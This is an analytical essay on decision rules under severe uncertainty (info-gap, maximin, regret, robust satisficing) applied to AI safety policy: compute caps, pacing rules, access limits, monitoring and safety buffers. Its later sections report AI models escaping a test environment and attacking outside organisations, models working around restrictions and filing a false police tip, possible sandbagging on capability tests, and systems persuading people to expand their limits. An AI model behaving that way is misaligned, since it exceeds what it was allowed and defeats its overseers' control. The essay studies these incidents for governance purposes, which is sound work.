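The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticised info-gap theory for many years. In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007), he argues that the best estimate is probably poor under severe uncertainty, so an option's performance near the estimate is little evidence of its performance elsewhere. He proves that an option's robustness stays the same however far the full range of possibilities extends beyond the point where the option fails. For example, the bank with leverage of 10 has a robustness of 10 percent whether the largest conceivable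 fall in its assets is 12 percent or 90 percent. Sniedovich concludes that info-gap theory "simply takes no notice of" severe uncertainty.

Sniedovich gives the example of an investor who divides money between two assets and needs a return of at least 10. If the investor estimates that the assets will return 16 and 14, info-gap theory recommends putting 60 percent of the money in the asset with the higher estimate. If the estimates are 20 and 20, it recommends an equal split, and the robustness score nearly doubles. Without a good reason to trust one pair of estimates over the other, the investor has no good reason to prefer either recommendation. Sniedovich also shows that info-gap theory is mathematically a special case of maximin, which ranks options by their worst outcomes.

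Ben-Haim replies, in his paper with Demertzis, that h has no upper limit, so the method does not assume that errors are small. Maximin requires an analyst to specify the worst case, which may be unknown, while info-gap theory requires only the worst tolerable result, which a bank or regulator can often supply. The two methods can therefore recommend different options.

This answers the objection that the method covers only small errors, but not the objection that it depends on the estimate. Although h can grow without limit, the calculation for each option stops at the first failure, so nothing beyond that point affects the score. An option that fails only close to the estimate would therefore rank below one that works only close to the estimate.

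This hardly matters for a bank's solvency. A larger fall in asset values is always worse than a smaller one, so a bank that fails at 10 percent will also fail at 20 percent. The accounts also provide a reasonable starting point, although an error in them uses up some of the margin. If they overstate the assets by £5 billion, a bank that appears able to survive a 10 percent fall can survive a fall of only about 5 percent.

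AI developers have no comparable scale for most of the things that could go wrong. An AI system might give dangerous medical advice, or copy itself onto other companies' computers. Both would depart from what its developers expected, but they have no unit for measuring which departure is larger. Info-gap analysis therefore suits AI safety measures best when failure depends on a single quantity, such as how much money an AI agent can spend.

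### An invented example with four scenarios

Suppose a government is choosing between no limit on AI development, a cap on how powerful AI systems may be, and a complete halt. Its advisers have described four scenarios. In A, AI is safe and very useful. In B, criminals use it to do serious harm. In C, the most powerful systems escape human control. In D, a pandemic begins and AI would speed up the search for a vaccine. The scores are invented, and higher scores are better.

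| | A | B | C | D | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 | −50 | −100 | 20 | −100 | 110 |
| Cap | 80 | 20 | −40 | 10 | −40 | 50 |
| Halt | 0 | 10 | 10 | −60 | −60 | 100 |

Each of the three beats each of the others in at least one scenario, so none dominates another. Maximin favours the cap because its worst score, −40, is the highest of the three worst scores.

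A measure's regret in a scenario is the difference between its score and the score of the best available measure. In scenario C, the halt has the best score, 10. The cap scores −40, so its regret is 50, and having no limit scores −100, so its regret is 110. A government that wants to minimize its largest regret should also choose the cap.

Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting any result that is good enough. If the government accepts any score of −50 or better, the cap is acceptable in all four scenarios, and each of the other two measures is acceptable in three. The cap therefore ranks first on all three tests.

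We can now add a scenario E that none of the advisers had imagined, in which any limit shifts AI work to a less careful developer in another country.

| | Score in E | Worst score, A to E | Largest regret, A to E | Acceptable scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 20 | −100 | 110 | 4 of 5 |
| Cap | −120 | −120 | 140 | 4 of 5 |
| Halt | −120 | −120 | 140 | 3 of 5 |

Having no limit now wins on both worst score and largest regret, although the scores in A to D are unchanged. On the satisficing test, the cap and no limit are tied. The new scenario affects that test less because it counts failures and ignores their size, so −120 counts the same as −51. Ignoring size is a serious defect in a test for measures against catastrophes.

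If the government treats A to D as equally likely, the cap has a higher expected score than no limit as long as the probability of E is below about 15 percent. This is a good argument for the cap if E is unlikely, but it relies on probabilities, which these tests were meant to avoid. A government can also make this argument only if it has already thought of E.

### When to choose by the worst case

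The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offers a case in which maximin seems obviously right. One option will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and another will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, you should take the second. Gardiner was building on John Rawls, who thought maximin made most sense when there are no reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the alternatives could turn out unacceptably badly.

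Sunstein doubts that regulators often meet the condition about gains. He argues that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate extraordinary benefits for health, safety and income. But he rejects a standard criticism of maximin, that only someone with an infinite aversion to risk would follow it, because it assumes the chooser knows the probabilities.

Sunstein thinks a regulator who does not know the probabilities can still ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much avoiding it would cost. Suppose that, compared with a ban, a new technology would bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. A regulator following maximin would ban the technology to avoid the possible loss, but a government that can easily absorb a $10 million loss should allow it. Sunstein would use maximin when one option has a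 far worse worst case than the other, the possible gains are similar, and avoiding the worst case does not cause very large losses.

The invented example roughly meets these conditions before E is added. Compared with no limit, the cap raises the worst score by 60 points and lowers the best by only 20. A halt raises the worst score by 40 but lowers the best by 90, so the case for a halt is much weaker. Once E is added, the cap's worst and best scores are both lower than those for no limit, so Sunstein's reasoning no longer supports the cap.

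Sunstein offers no formula for the hardest cases, but he thinks it is reasonable to take strong protective measures against a possible catastrophe of unknown probability if waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He includes AI among his examples.

### Whether "good enough in most scenarios" is a rational rule

RAND's analysts usually recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing a plan that does well enough across a wide range of futures. Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether this rule is rational or just convenient. They say planners cannot yet point to a track record, because the method is fairly new and many of the decisions it informs will take decades to play out. So the case for it must rest on the reasoning behind it.

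One difficulty lies in judging a measure by whether it works in most cases. A planner who prefers a measure that fails in 25 of 200 cases to one that fails in 120, without considering which cases are likelier, seems to be treating all the cases as equally likely. But planners use this method because they do not think they can assign probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad find this objection hard to avoid when the cases are possible futures, exactly one of which will happen.

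In the invented example, the advisers can break the tie in either direction just by describing one of the scenarios in more detail. Suppose they divide scenario C into two versions, in which AI systems escape control by accident or through sabotage, and leave the scores as they were. The cap is now acceptable in five scenarios out of six, and having no limit is acceptable in four. If they instead divide E into two versions, one for each of two countries where the careless developer might be, having no limit is acceptable in five out of six and the cap in four.

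Robust satisficing may also let a planner choose a dominated option. If two plans are both good enough in enough scenarios, the rule accepts either, even if one does better than the other in every scenario. As an easy repair, Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating robust satisficing as a minimum standard and using other grounds, such as dominance, to choose among the plans that meet it.

They also disagree with RAND's analysts, who often define a satisfactory plan as one with small regret, partly because decision makers want choices that will not look foolish in hindsight. But regret depends on which other options are available. Suppose the original four-scenario table also included a crash programme of defensive research that scores 100 in C and −200 in the other three scenarios. No sensible government would choose it, but it raises the best available score in C. The cap's maximum regret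 therefore rises from 50 to 140, while the halt's stays at 100. The halt now has the lowest maximum regret, although neither the halt's scores nor the cap's have changed.

Mogensen and Thorstad would use a fixed threshold rather than regret. In their example, people discover that it is too late to prevent a runaway greenhouse effect that will make the Earth uninhabitable. No available choice would involve any regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe. A fixed threshold also seems better for AI safety, because the loss of most human lives would be unacceptable even if no measure could have prevented it.

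Mogensen and Thorstad reach no firm conclusion about robust satisficing itself. They compare it to an election in which each set of probabilities counts as a voter and votes for every plan that is acceptable under it. This system avoids one fault of ordinary elections, where two similar candidates can split their supporters' votes and let a less popular rival win. But some other voting systems need no threshold of acceptability, and Mogensen and Thorstad do not show that this one is the best.

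### What rival forecasters of AI agree on

Nobody appears to have published a full Robust Decision Making study of AI safety measures, although some have been proposed. Such a study would need a model that predicts what each measure would do. RAND could build such a model for the Inland Empire because hydrologists understand how rain reaches an aquifer. There is no equally well-understood way to calculate how an audit requirement would affect AI accidents ten years later, so many of the scores would be guesses.

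An informal substitute is to find people who expect very different futures and see which measures they all accept. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, which describes AI transforming the world very quickly once it automates AI research. In the same month Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which expects AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. That November, members of both groups published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

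Both camps agreed on a substantial list of measures. Researchers should keep working on alignment (training AI systems to behave as people intend), but nobody should rely on it as the only defence. People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and give none enough power to cause a catastrophe. Current systems should not have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. The developers of the most advanced systems should disclose their safety measures and accept independent audits, and whistleblowers should have stronger protection. Governments should build up technical expertise and watch for rapid AI progress that companies keep secret. They also agreed that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good.

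The two camps describe many such actions as "sensible in any possible future world", but their agreement supports a much weaker claim. They disagree sharply about the long run, but say that their predictions for the next few years overlap a great deal. At a workshop in July 2025, some of them looked for strong near-term disagreements and were surprised to find none. They all thought that strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people do at least as well as the best of them, would probably not arrive before 2029. If they support the same measures because they expect the same next few years, their agreement depends on a shared forecast.

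Two forecasts would cover very little of the range of possible futures, even if they were completely different. For example, one forecaster might have expected less rain and drier aquifers but normal imports, while another expected trouble with imports but normal rain. Both could have endorsed the 2005 water plan, which would have failed if all these problems had occurred together. Two camps can also overlook the same scenario, as the government's advisers overlooked E.

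People can also agree more easily that a measure is beneficial than on how much of it to have. The joint essay supports audits without saying what they should cost or what should happen to a developer that fails one. A cap in the invented example would need a number, and the two camps might choose very different ones. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for agreement at an even more general level in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*. They argue that humanity needs a way of living alongside AI in which people keep meaningful agency, and enough stability among competing powers to make that possible. Few people would object to either goal, but neither is specific enough to test against a scenario.

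This kind of exercise is more informative when the camps disagree. If only one camp accepts a measure, the measure's value probably depends on that camp's forecast, which is useful to know for a government that isn't sure whom to believe. The joint essay contains such a disagreement about controlling AI systems by means other than alignment. Both camps want these controls, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect them to help manage the effects of AI. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland agree about weaker systems, but expect the controls to fail as AI systems become increasingly superhuman, which is the scenario they fear most.

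## Caps on what an AI system can damage

The rival forecasters of AI agreed that people should give no AI system enough power to cause a catastrophe. To turn that principle into a limit like a bank's leverage limit, someone has to choose what to measure, set a maximum and hold developers to it before anything goes wrong. Some proposals cap how capable AI systems may become, or how quickly. For example, a government might ban training models above a certain size. Other proposals limit what a system can access, however capable it is. A hospital might let a model draft letters but not change prescriptions.

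### Ceilings on compute

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model, and developers measure it by counting arithmetic operations. More compute has generally produced more capable models. Compute is also hard to conceal, because the largest training runs need many thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies make.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) proposes hard caps of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. The training cap is meant to stop AI systems from becoming too powerful, and the running cap to stop them from working too quickly. Governments would enforce the caps through laws and security features in the chips.

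A leading AI chip of 2023 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed, so the running cap equals the combined speed of about 100,000 such chips. One American developer already had a cluster of that size when CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* appeared, and others were heading for 300,000 to 500,000 chips. A cluster of 500,000, working at 40 percent of full speed, would use up the training allowance in about two months. The cap would therefore restrict the largest developers and almost nobody else.

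Some laws already contain compute thresholds that trigger extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents, but do not cap the compute a developer may use. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a 2025 California law, Senate Bill 53, covers models above 10²⁶. The nearest equivalent in banking would be a rule that large banks must file more reports.

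### What a compute ceiling misses

A bank's leverage shows how large a loss the bank can survive, but no similar formula converts a number of computing operations into the amount of damage an AI system could do. A compute ceiling limits damage only loosely, because compute is a rough guide to capability and capability is a rough guide to damage.

Better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same compute. CNAS, a Washington think tank, once estimated that better algorithms and hardware together were cutting the cost of training a model to any given level of capability about 1,000-fold every five years. If algorithms alone halved the number of operations needed each year, then after five years a developer under a ceiling of 10²⁷ operations could train a model that would have needed 32 times as many at the start. A regulator could keep lowering the ceiling to compensate,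 but would have to estimate how fast algorithms were improving.

That rate could also change suddenly. *Takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic* guesses that improvements other than compute drove about half of AI progress over five years, and that they might come ten times faster once AI can do the research itself. The ceiling would then loosen 32-fold in six months instead of five years, just when people would most want it to hold.

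A developer can also improve a model's results by using more compute when the model runs, rather than when it is trained. OpenAI's o1 model gave better results when it had more time and compute to think before answering. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how DeepSeek, then a little-known Chinese company, soon produced a comparable model with a fraction of the compute. Aguirre's cap on running speed partly deals with the compute used to run a model. But if a thousand copies of a model work together on one task, the regulator has to decide whether to count them as one system or a thousand.

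Specialised models can be dangerous at a much smaller size. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, but lowered the threshold to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, evidently because the officials who wrote it thought a biology model a thousand times smaller could be just as worrying. Aguirre is most worried about systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, so his ceiling is not aimed at these specialised models. He would use legal liability and graded safety rules alongside the caps.

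### Ceilings on the pace of progress

A government could instead limit how fast AI grows more capable. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. That September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow down so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up.

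*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes options with specific numerical limits. One option would require the leading companies to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on running models for customers and 25 percent on safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Another would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.

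One advantage of the nine-month rule is that it is strictest when progress is fastest. According to IFP, a US think tank, the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, has been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, a nine-month-old model can complete tasks about 40 percent as long as a new one. If doubling took three years, the figure would be 84 percent and the rule would hardly matter. If it took one month, the figure would be about 0.2 percent. The regulator doesn't need to predict which of these will happen. Lifland and colleagues point out that people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself can therefore accept the rule, because they expect it to have little effect.

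Lifland and colleagues would ideally limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1 percent a month. The choice between this threshold and a fixed share of compute resembles the banking dispute over risk weights and the leverage ratio. A fixed share of compute treats all research alike, and most of the extra time it gains comes early, when systems are less capable and the time is less useful. A risk threshold rewards a company for choosing a safer design, but only if the assessors' estimates are accurate. Companies would also lobby the assessors, and a hostile government could use the estimates to punish a firm it disliked. Lifland and colleagues think a fixed share of compute would be harder to abuse because a breach is easier to prove.

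A threshold like their 1 percent depends heavily on forecasts, so someone with different estimates would arrive at a different limit. They assume, for illustration, that AI development at full speed would carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, that regulation could cut this to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China, and that three companies would share the remaining risk.

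Legislators have begun to draft limits on the pace of AI development. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the US House, would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call it the first bill to tackle the pace of AI directly, and think it would in effect let the Center ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The bill would also include civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

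Somebody would still have to decide how to measure growth in capabilities and how much of it to allow. Most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months, and task lengths will have grown about sixfold by then if they keep doubling every seven months. However, the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

Other proposals do contain numbers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asks for legal speed limits on AI that improves AI. Parekh reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) that Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one, and that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. A California bill introduced in December 2026 would cap the share of compute that the five fastest-moving AI companies can use for self-improvement, and the state's emergency services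 office would adjust the cap every quarter (Focal News, *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*, 2026).

IFP would start slowing research only when the research crosses a threshold that experts have linked to severe risks. Companies would then have reasons to shift staff and compute towards safety research or towards spreading existing AI. This limits the losses if the dangers never appear, which matters because slower progress could also delay new medicines. But the experts have to identify dangerous research activities beforehand, and they may miss some.

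### What happens when a cap ends

Critics argue that compute ceilings and pauses create an overhang, a build-up of chips and better algorithms that allows a sudden jump in AI capability when the limit ends. Suppose a cap holds AI at one level for four years, while each year the number of chips triples and better algorithms halve the compute that a given model needs. When the cap ends, developers have 81 times as many chips and need only one-sixteenth of the compute for a given model, so they can immediately train with the equivalent of about 1,300 times as much compute. Without the cap, the same increase would have come in stages, and people could have found and fixed problems at each stage.

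The size of the jump depends on what developers do while they wait. They might buy fewer chips if they expected a cap to last. But under the 70 percent rule, they would keep buying chips to serve customers and could later switch many of them to training. Lifland and colleagues accept that this is a danger for international agreements, which might last for years and leave a lot of compute available for a race if they collapsed. They have proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", a threat to destroy computing capacity if the deal falls apart. They worry less about a cap in one country, which they expect to last about a year at most.

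A regulator could also spread out the jump by raising the cap in steps, provided it is still in charge when the cap ends and a new government doesn't abolish the cap all at once. The objection is strongest if nobody uses the time under the cap to make AI safer, since a jump after four years of successful safety research might be less dangerous than gradual progress without that research.

There is little evidence on how large an overhang would be. US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are the closest thing to a real compute ceiling. DeepSeek made rapid progress on efficiency with fewer chips, but the shortage may not have caused that progress, because efficient algorithms also save money for companies with plenty of chips.

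### Work that moves to other developers

A cap may also give the lead to a company or country it doesn't cover. The government's advisers overlooked this possibility in the invented example. When Anthropic called for a pause earlier in 2026, Scientific American quoted an objection that Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, "would never slow down". A law that binds every American company would meet that objection, but it would not bind companies in China. Amodei opposes a complete halt partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

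China has less compute than the United States but may still catch up. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train their best models, so a country with less in total can still train competitive ones. The shortage does make it harder to offer AI to many users. CSIS judged that China had enough chips to match the largest American training runs of the time, but expected a single leading model to need millions of chips by 2030.

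Lifland and colleagues estimate that Chinese developers are four to eight months behind American ones. They think China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying American algorithms and training on the outputs of American models. A US cap would slow both countries to some extent, and the United States could speed up again if China got too close. It could also use the time to protect its models from theft, since racing ahead gains very little if Chinese spies can steal a new model soon after it is finished.

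These replies support a temporary cap whose length depends on the size of the lead. If China needed only three months to catch up, the cap would have to end much sooner. A leverage limit has no such expiry date. A lasting cap on AI would need other countries to join. As an incentive, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests letting countries import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their AI regulation. This would have less effect on a country that can make its own chips.

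### Limits on access and permissions

An AI system that cannot reach a power station's controls cannot misuse them, however capable it is. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, base *The Loss of Control Playbook* on this idea. Predicting whether a system will escape human control requires knowing what it can do and what it tends to do, and people understand neither well. But they already decide where to use a system and what to connect it to, so the playbook recommends starting with those decisions.

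They divide these decisions into three parts. The deployment context is the task and its setting, the affordances are the tools and resources the system can reach, and the permissions are what it may do with them. Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The context is customer service, the affordances are the payment system and the customer database, and the permissions let the agent refund up to £50 per order and read addresses but not change them. If the payment system also stops all refunds after £2,000 in a day, the shop cannot lose more than that in daily refunds, whatever the cause, as with the $500 limit on the purchasing agent's card.

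Stix and colleagues borrow the principle of least privilege from computer security, under which a system gets only the permissions its task requires. This largely avoids the need to think of every harmful action and forbid it. For example, a shop that permits its system only to issue refunds and look up addresses needs to know only what its own staff do when they process a refund. Least privilege therefore depends less on a forecast than a compute ceiling does.

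The cap still covers only some kinds of loss. The refund agent can read every customer's address, so it could leak them all despite the £2,000 limit. Stix and colleagues therefore also tell developers to consider every action that a tool could make possible, so developers again rely on an incomplete list. They want developers to check whether a failure could spread to other systems, and whether the setting is high-stakes, such as the military, critical infrastructure or AI research.

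Stix and colleagues also expect growing pressure to loosen the limits, because agents are more useful with more access and companies and governments will keep granting it. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be an AI system with the wrong goals or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger.

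Stix and colleagues warn that a very capable system might get around the limits by persuading people to expand them. The £2,000 limit, for example, would fail if the system persuaded the employee who can raise it.

### When supervision comes too late

Many companies give AI agents wide access and rely on monitoring to catch mistakes. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that this cannot work against an irreversible disaster. The authors, who work at the Federal Reserve, start from the formula banks use for expected losses on loans, which multiplies the probability of default, the share of the loan lost and the amount owed. Their version for AI agents is:

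expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

The blast radius is how much the action can affect. A limit on access reduces it directly, without anyone having to know the probability.

Nagaraj and Lee then consider what supervisors can achieve by watching the agents as they run and stepping in. They conclude that no method of supervision can change the chance that an irreversible event affecting the whole system eventually happens. That chance depends only on how often such events arise.

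In the simplest case, such events arise at a constant average rate of λ per year, and the chance of at least one within T years is 1 − e^(−λT). If λ is 0.01, the chance over ten years is about 9.5 percent. Faster alarms and better shutdown procedures don't change λ, so the chance stays the same. If the operator halves λ by disconnecting half the agents that could cause the event, the chance drops to about 4.9 percent.

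The result depends on an assumption that Nagaraj and Lee call commit-exogeneity, meaning that the irreversible action arrives independently of anything the monitors see or do. Given this assumption, the conclusion follows almost immediately. The assumption is reasonable for an agent that can make an irrevocable payment in one step, because the money has gone by the time an alarm sounds. It is less reasonable when a disaster takes many steps. In July 2026, several unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a test environment, took over a computing cluster and attacked outside organisations, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Monitors who had noticed the first step could have stopped the later ones. A bank can also make the assumption false by holding every large payment until a person approves it.

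The theorem is therefore most useful as a test of whether an agent can do something irreversible before anyone could react. If it can, its operator should remove that ability rather than rely on monitoring. Nagaraj and Lee also run numerical experiments, but they use illustrative values for the main quantities, so the results show how the model behaves but don't estimate how likely a real disaster is.

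A similar conclusion applies to many agents that share one underlying model. Suppose a bank runs 1,000 agents and each has a 1 percent chance of failing this year. If the failures are independent, about ten agents will fail, and almost certainly no more than 30. If all 1,000 share a model with a hidden flaw that has a 1 percent chance of appearing, the average is still ten, but there is a 1 percent chance that all of them fail at once. Adding more agents that use the same model doesn't reduce that chance. A rule that no model may run more than 200 of the agents would limit the damage from one flaw to 200 agents, provided the other models don't have the same flaw. This is the macroprudential version of an access limit, and it would apply equally to forty banks that all used the same model.

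Separating the agents' computer systems also helps stop failures from spreading, but Nagaraj and Lee show that it may not be enough if a compromised agent can persuade another to act by sending it messages.

Their last chapter compares prevention with detection as AI improves. If an operator removes a dangerous ability completely, for instance by giving agents no connection to the payment system, the protection holds however capable later agents become. With detection, the operator has to keep improving it as agents get better at avoiding it. This is a strong argument for removing access instead of supervising it, but it assumes that the access stays removed, and a similar assumption failed when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment that was supposed to have no way out.

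### A cap that came after the surprise

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic judged the overall impact to be minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

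The suspension covers much more than the problem that prompted it. As long as the isolation holds, a model with no internet access cannot file a false report, break into a server or do anything else to an outside website, including things nobody at Anthropic has considered. Anthropic could instead have blocked police websites or trained its models not to submit false reports, but either would have addressed only the kind of incident it already knew about.

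Unlike a leverage limit, however, this cap was imposed only after a loss. Researchers could see every day that internet access made the evaluations more realistic, while the harm it might do was hypothetical until it happened. The suspension also applies only to evaluations. Customers still use Claude on the live internet, where Anthropic would lose far more by switching off access.

### Measuring, paying for and enforcing the caps

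Compute ceilings best meet the first of the five conditions for a working limit, which is that somebody can measure the limited quantity. Inspectors can count chips and check how long they ran. Capability itself is harder to measure because a company could train its models to do badly on tests, although Lifland and colleagues think auditors with enough access would usually catch this. Safety research is also hard to distinguish from work that makes models more capable. Their solution is to make companies publish nearly everything they do with the compute reserved for safety. A company that used this compute to improve its products would then pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors.

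Permissions are easy to list, but the list may not match what a system can reach. An agent with permission only to read email might find a password in a message and use it elsewhere. Permissions do meet the second condition, because more access means more possible damage. Compute meets it only roughly, since a small biology model could be more dangerous than a large chatbot.

The third condition is that the cap limits the loss whatever the cause, and access limits meet it clearly better than compute ceilings do. The shop can lose at most £2,000 a day in refunds. A ceiling of 10²⁷ operations may make a catastrophe less likely, but it sets no maximum loss, because the damage a model below the ceiling could do depends on who uses it and what they connect it to.

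A compute ceiling slows every use of the most advanced AI, including medical research, whereas an operator can set access limits for each agent, restricting a refund agent severely and leaving a research assistant with wide access. Access limits therefore block little useful work at first, but they block more as agents become good enough to do the work that the limits rule out. As with a leverage limit, the people whom the cap restricts every day may press for a looser one after a few years without serious trouble.

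Within one country, compute ceilings are easier to enforce than limits on agents' access, because a government can watch a few chip makers and large data centres more easily than the thousands of businesses that decide what their agents may do. Those businesses also have too little reason to be careful. Nagaraj and Lee find that when one operator's failure can spread to others, each operator spends less on prevention than would be best for all of them, and the shortfall grows with the damage its failure could cause elsewhere. A regulator could correct this by requiring minimum restrictions on access in the riskiest settings, such as payment systems and power grids, which have fewer operators to inspect, most of them already supervised.

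## Buffers that grow with capability

A limit on access stops an AI agent from doing certain things, while a buffer lets the developer go ahead after setting something aside in case of mistakes. Some buffers also grow with the risk. A bank must add capital as it adds assets, and several proposals would similarly require AI developers to increase their buffers as their systems become more capable.

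In AI safety, "buffer" can mean headroom, like the gap between a bridge's posted weight limit and the weight that would make it collapse. It can also mean a reserve of money or compute for safety work, or extra testing for riskier systems. Of the three, only a reserve can cover a loss after it has happened, because headroom and testing help only by preventing one.

### Headroom below a danger threshold

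The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules published in September 2023, included a sixfold "scaling buffer". Anthropic intended its tests to give warning while a model would still need about six times as much effective compute to acquire the dangerous ability. Effective compute takes account of better algorithms, so doubling their efficiency doubles the effective compute on the same chips.

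The time such a margin gives depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a later version, uses the example of a year in which compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a developer would use up a sixfold margin in about ten months. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and the margin would last about five months. A developer that needs eight months to build new safeguards would finish in time only in the first case.

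The margin also required Anthropic to predict the scale at which a dangerous ability would appear. In October 2024, Anthropic reported in its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin. It could not make confident predictions with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale at the time. In February 2026, it wrote that it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like.

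Later that month Anthropic rewrote the policy. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy included a commitment to pause development. The new version has a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as public goals and not hard commitments, and a report on risks every three to six months. Anthropic's reason for the change was that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to delay development if it is about to build a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same.

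### A share of the budget

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Like a leverage ratio, this rule sets one percentage regardless of which danger turns out to be real. The required spending grows with the budget, so a company that raised its AI research budget from $3 billion to $30 billion would have to spend at least $10 billion on safety and ethical use, up from $1 billion.

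But nobody can calculate how much harm a company prevents by spending a third of its research budget on safety. Lifland and colleagues' option is stricter and would give safety at least five-sixths of the compute a company does not use to serve customers. An auditor could check whether a company had met either target, but not whether the target was enough. Some safety problems may also need a new idea more than a larger budget.

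*Frontier AI lab misalignment risk lessons from trading post*, written by a former investment-bank trader, suggests that AI companies set aside part of their revenue as a reserve. The illustrative rates are 1 to 3 percent of revenue from specialised models whose outputs the company can formally verify, 5 to 10 percent for general models that have passed outside testing, and 20 to 35 percent or more for highly capable models whose reasoning nobody can check. At these rates, a company earning $10 billion from models in the riskiest group would free at least $1 billion of its reserve by making them safe enough for the middle group.

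The trader compares AI companies with bank trading desks before 2008, when risk managers had less power over traders. The researchers who check a company's models for misalignment often own shares in the company, so they too gain when it sells more. A mandatory reserve would make a poorly understood model less profitable, and investors would value the company less.

A reader objected that banks hold capital because they pose direct financial risks to others, whereas people who worry about misalignment mostly fear extinction or the loss of livelihoods. The trader agreed that those risks matter more, but said money is probably the only means of pressure policymakers have. On this view, the reserve works mainly as a price on risk. It could compensate the victims of a model that gave bad medical advice, but could not undo a catastrophe. To set the right price, a regulator would have to estimate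 how dangerous each group of models is.

### Mehta's scheme for testing riskier systems more

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, goes furthest in translating bank capital rules into AI rules. The scheme covers the systems that AI companies use internally, because these are often the most capable and are barely regulated. Company evaluators, contractors and outside researchers would report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government clearing house, which would pass each report to a specialist team with a response already planned. The scheme also sets buffers, using three measurements.

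Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a model could do if it were misaligned:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective compute used to train the model. A is the model's autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system in the industry. R is the model's reach, the share of other systems and users it can affect, also measured relative to the industry's maximum.

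Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) counts the time that experts have spent attacking the model to find its weaknesses:

CRTH = the sum, over all testers, of hours × independence × access

Independence is at most 1. Access is 1.0 for testers who can inspect the model's internal workings, 0.7 for those who can retrain it, 0.4 for those who can only query it at a high rate, and 0.2 for those with ordinary access.

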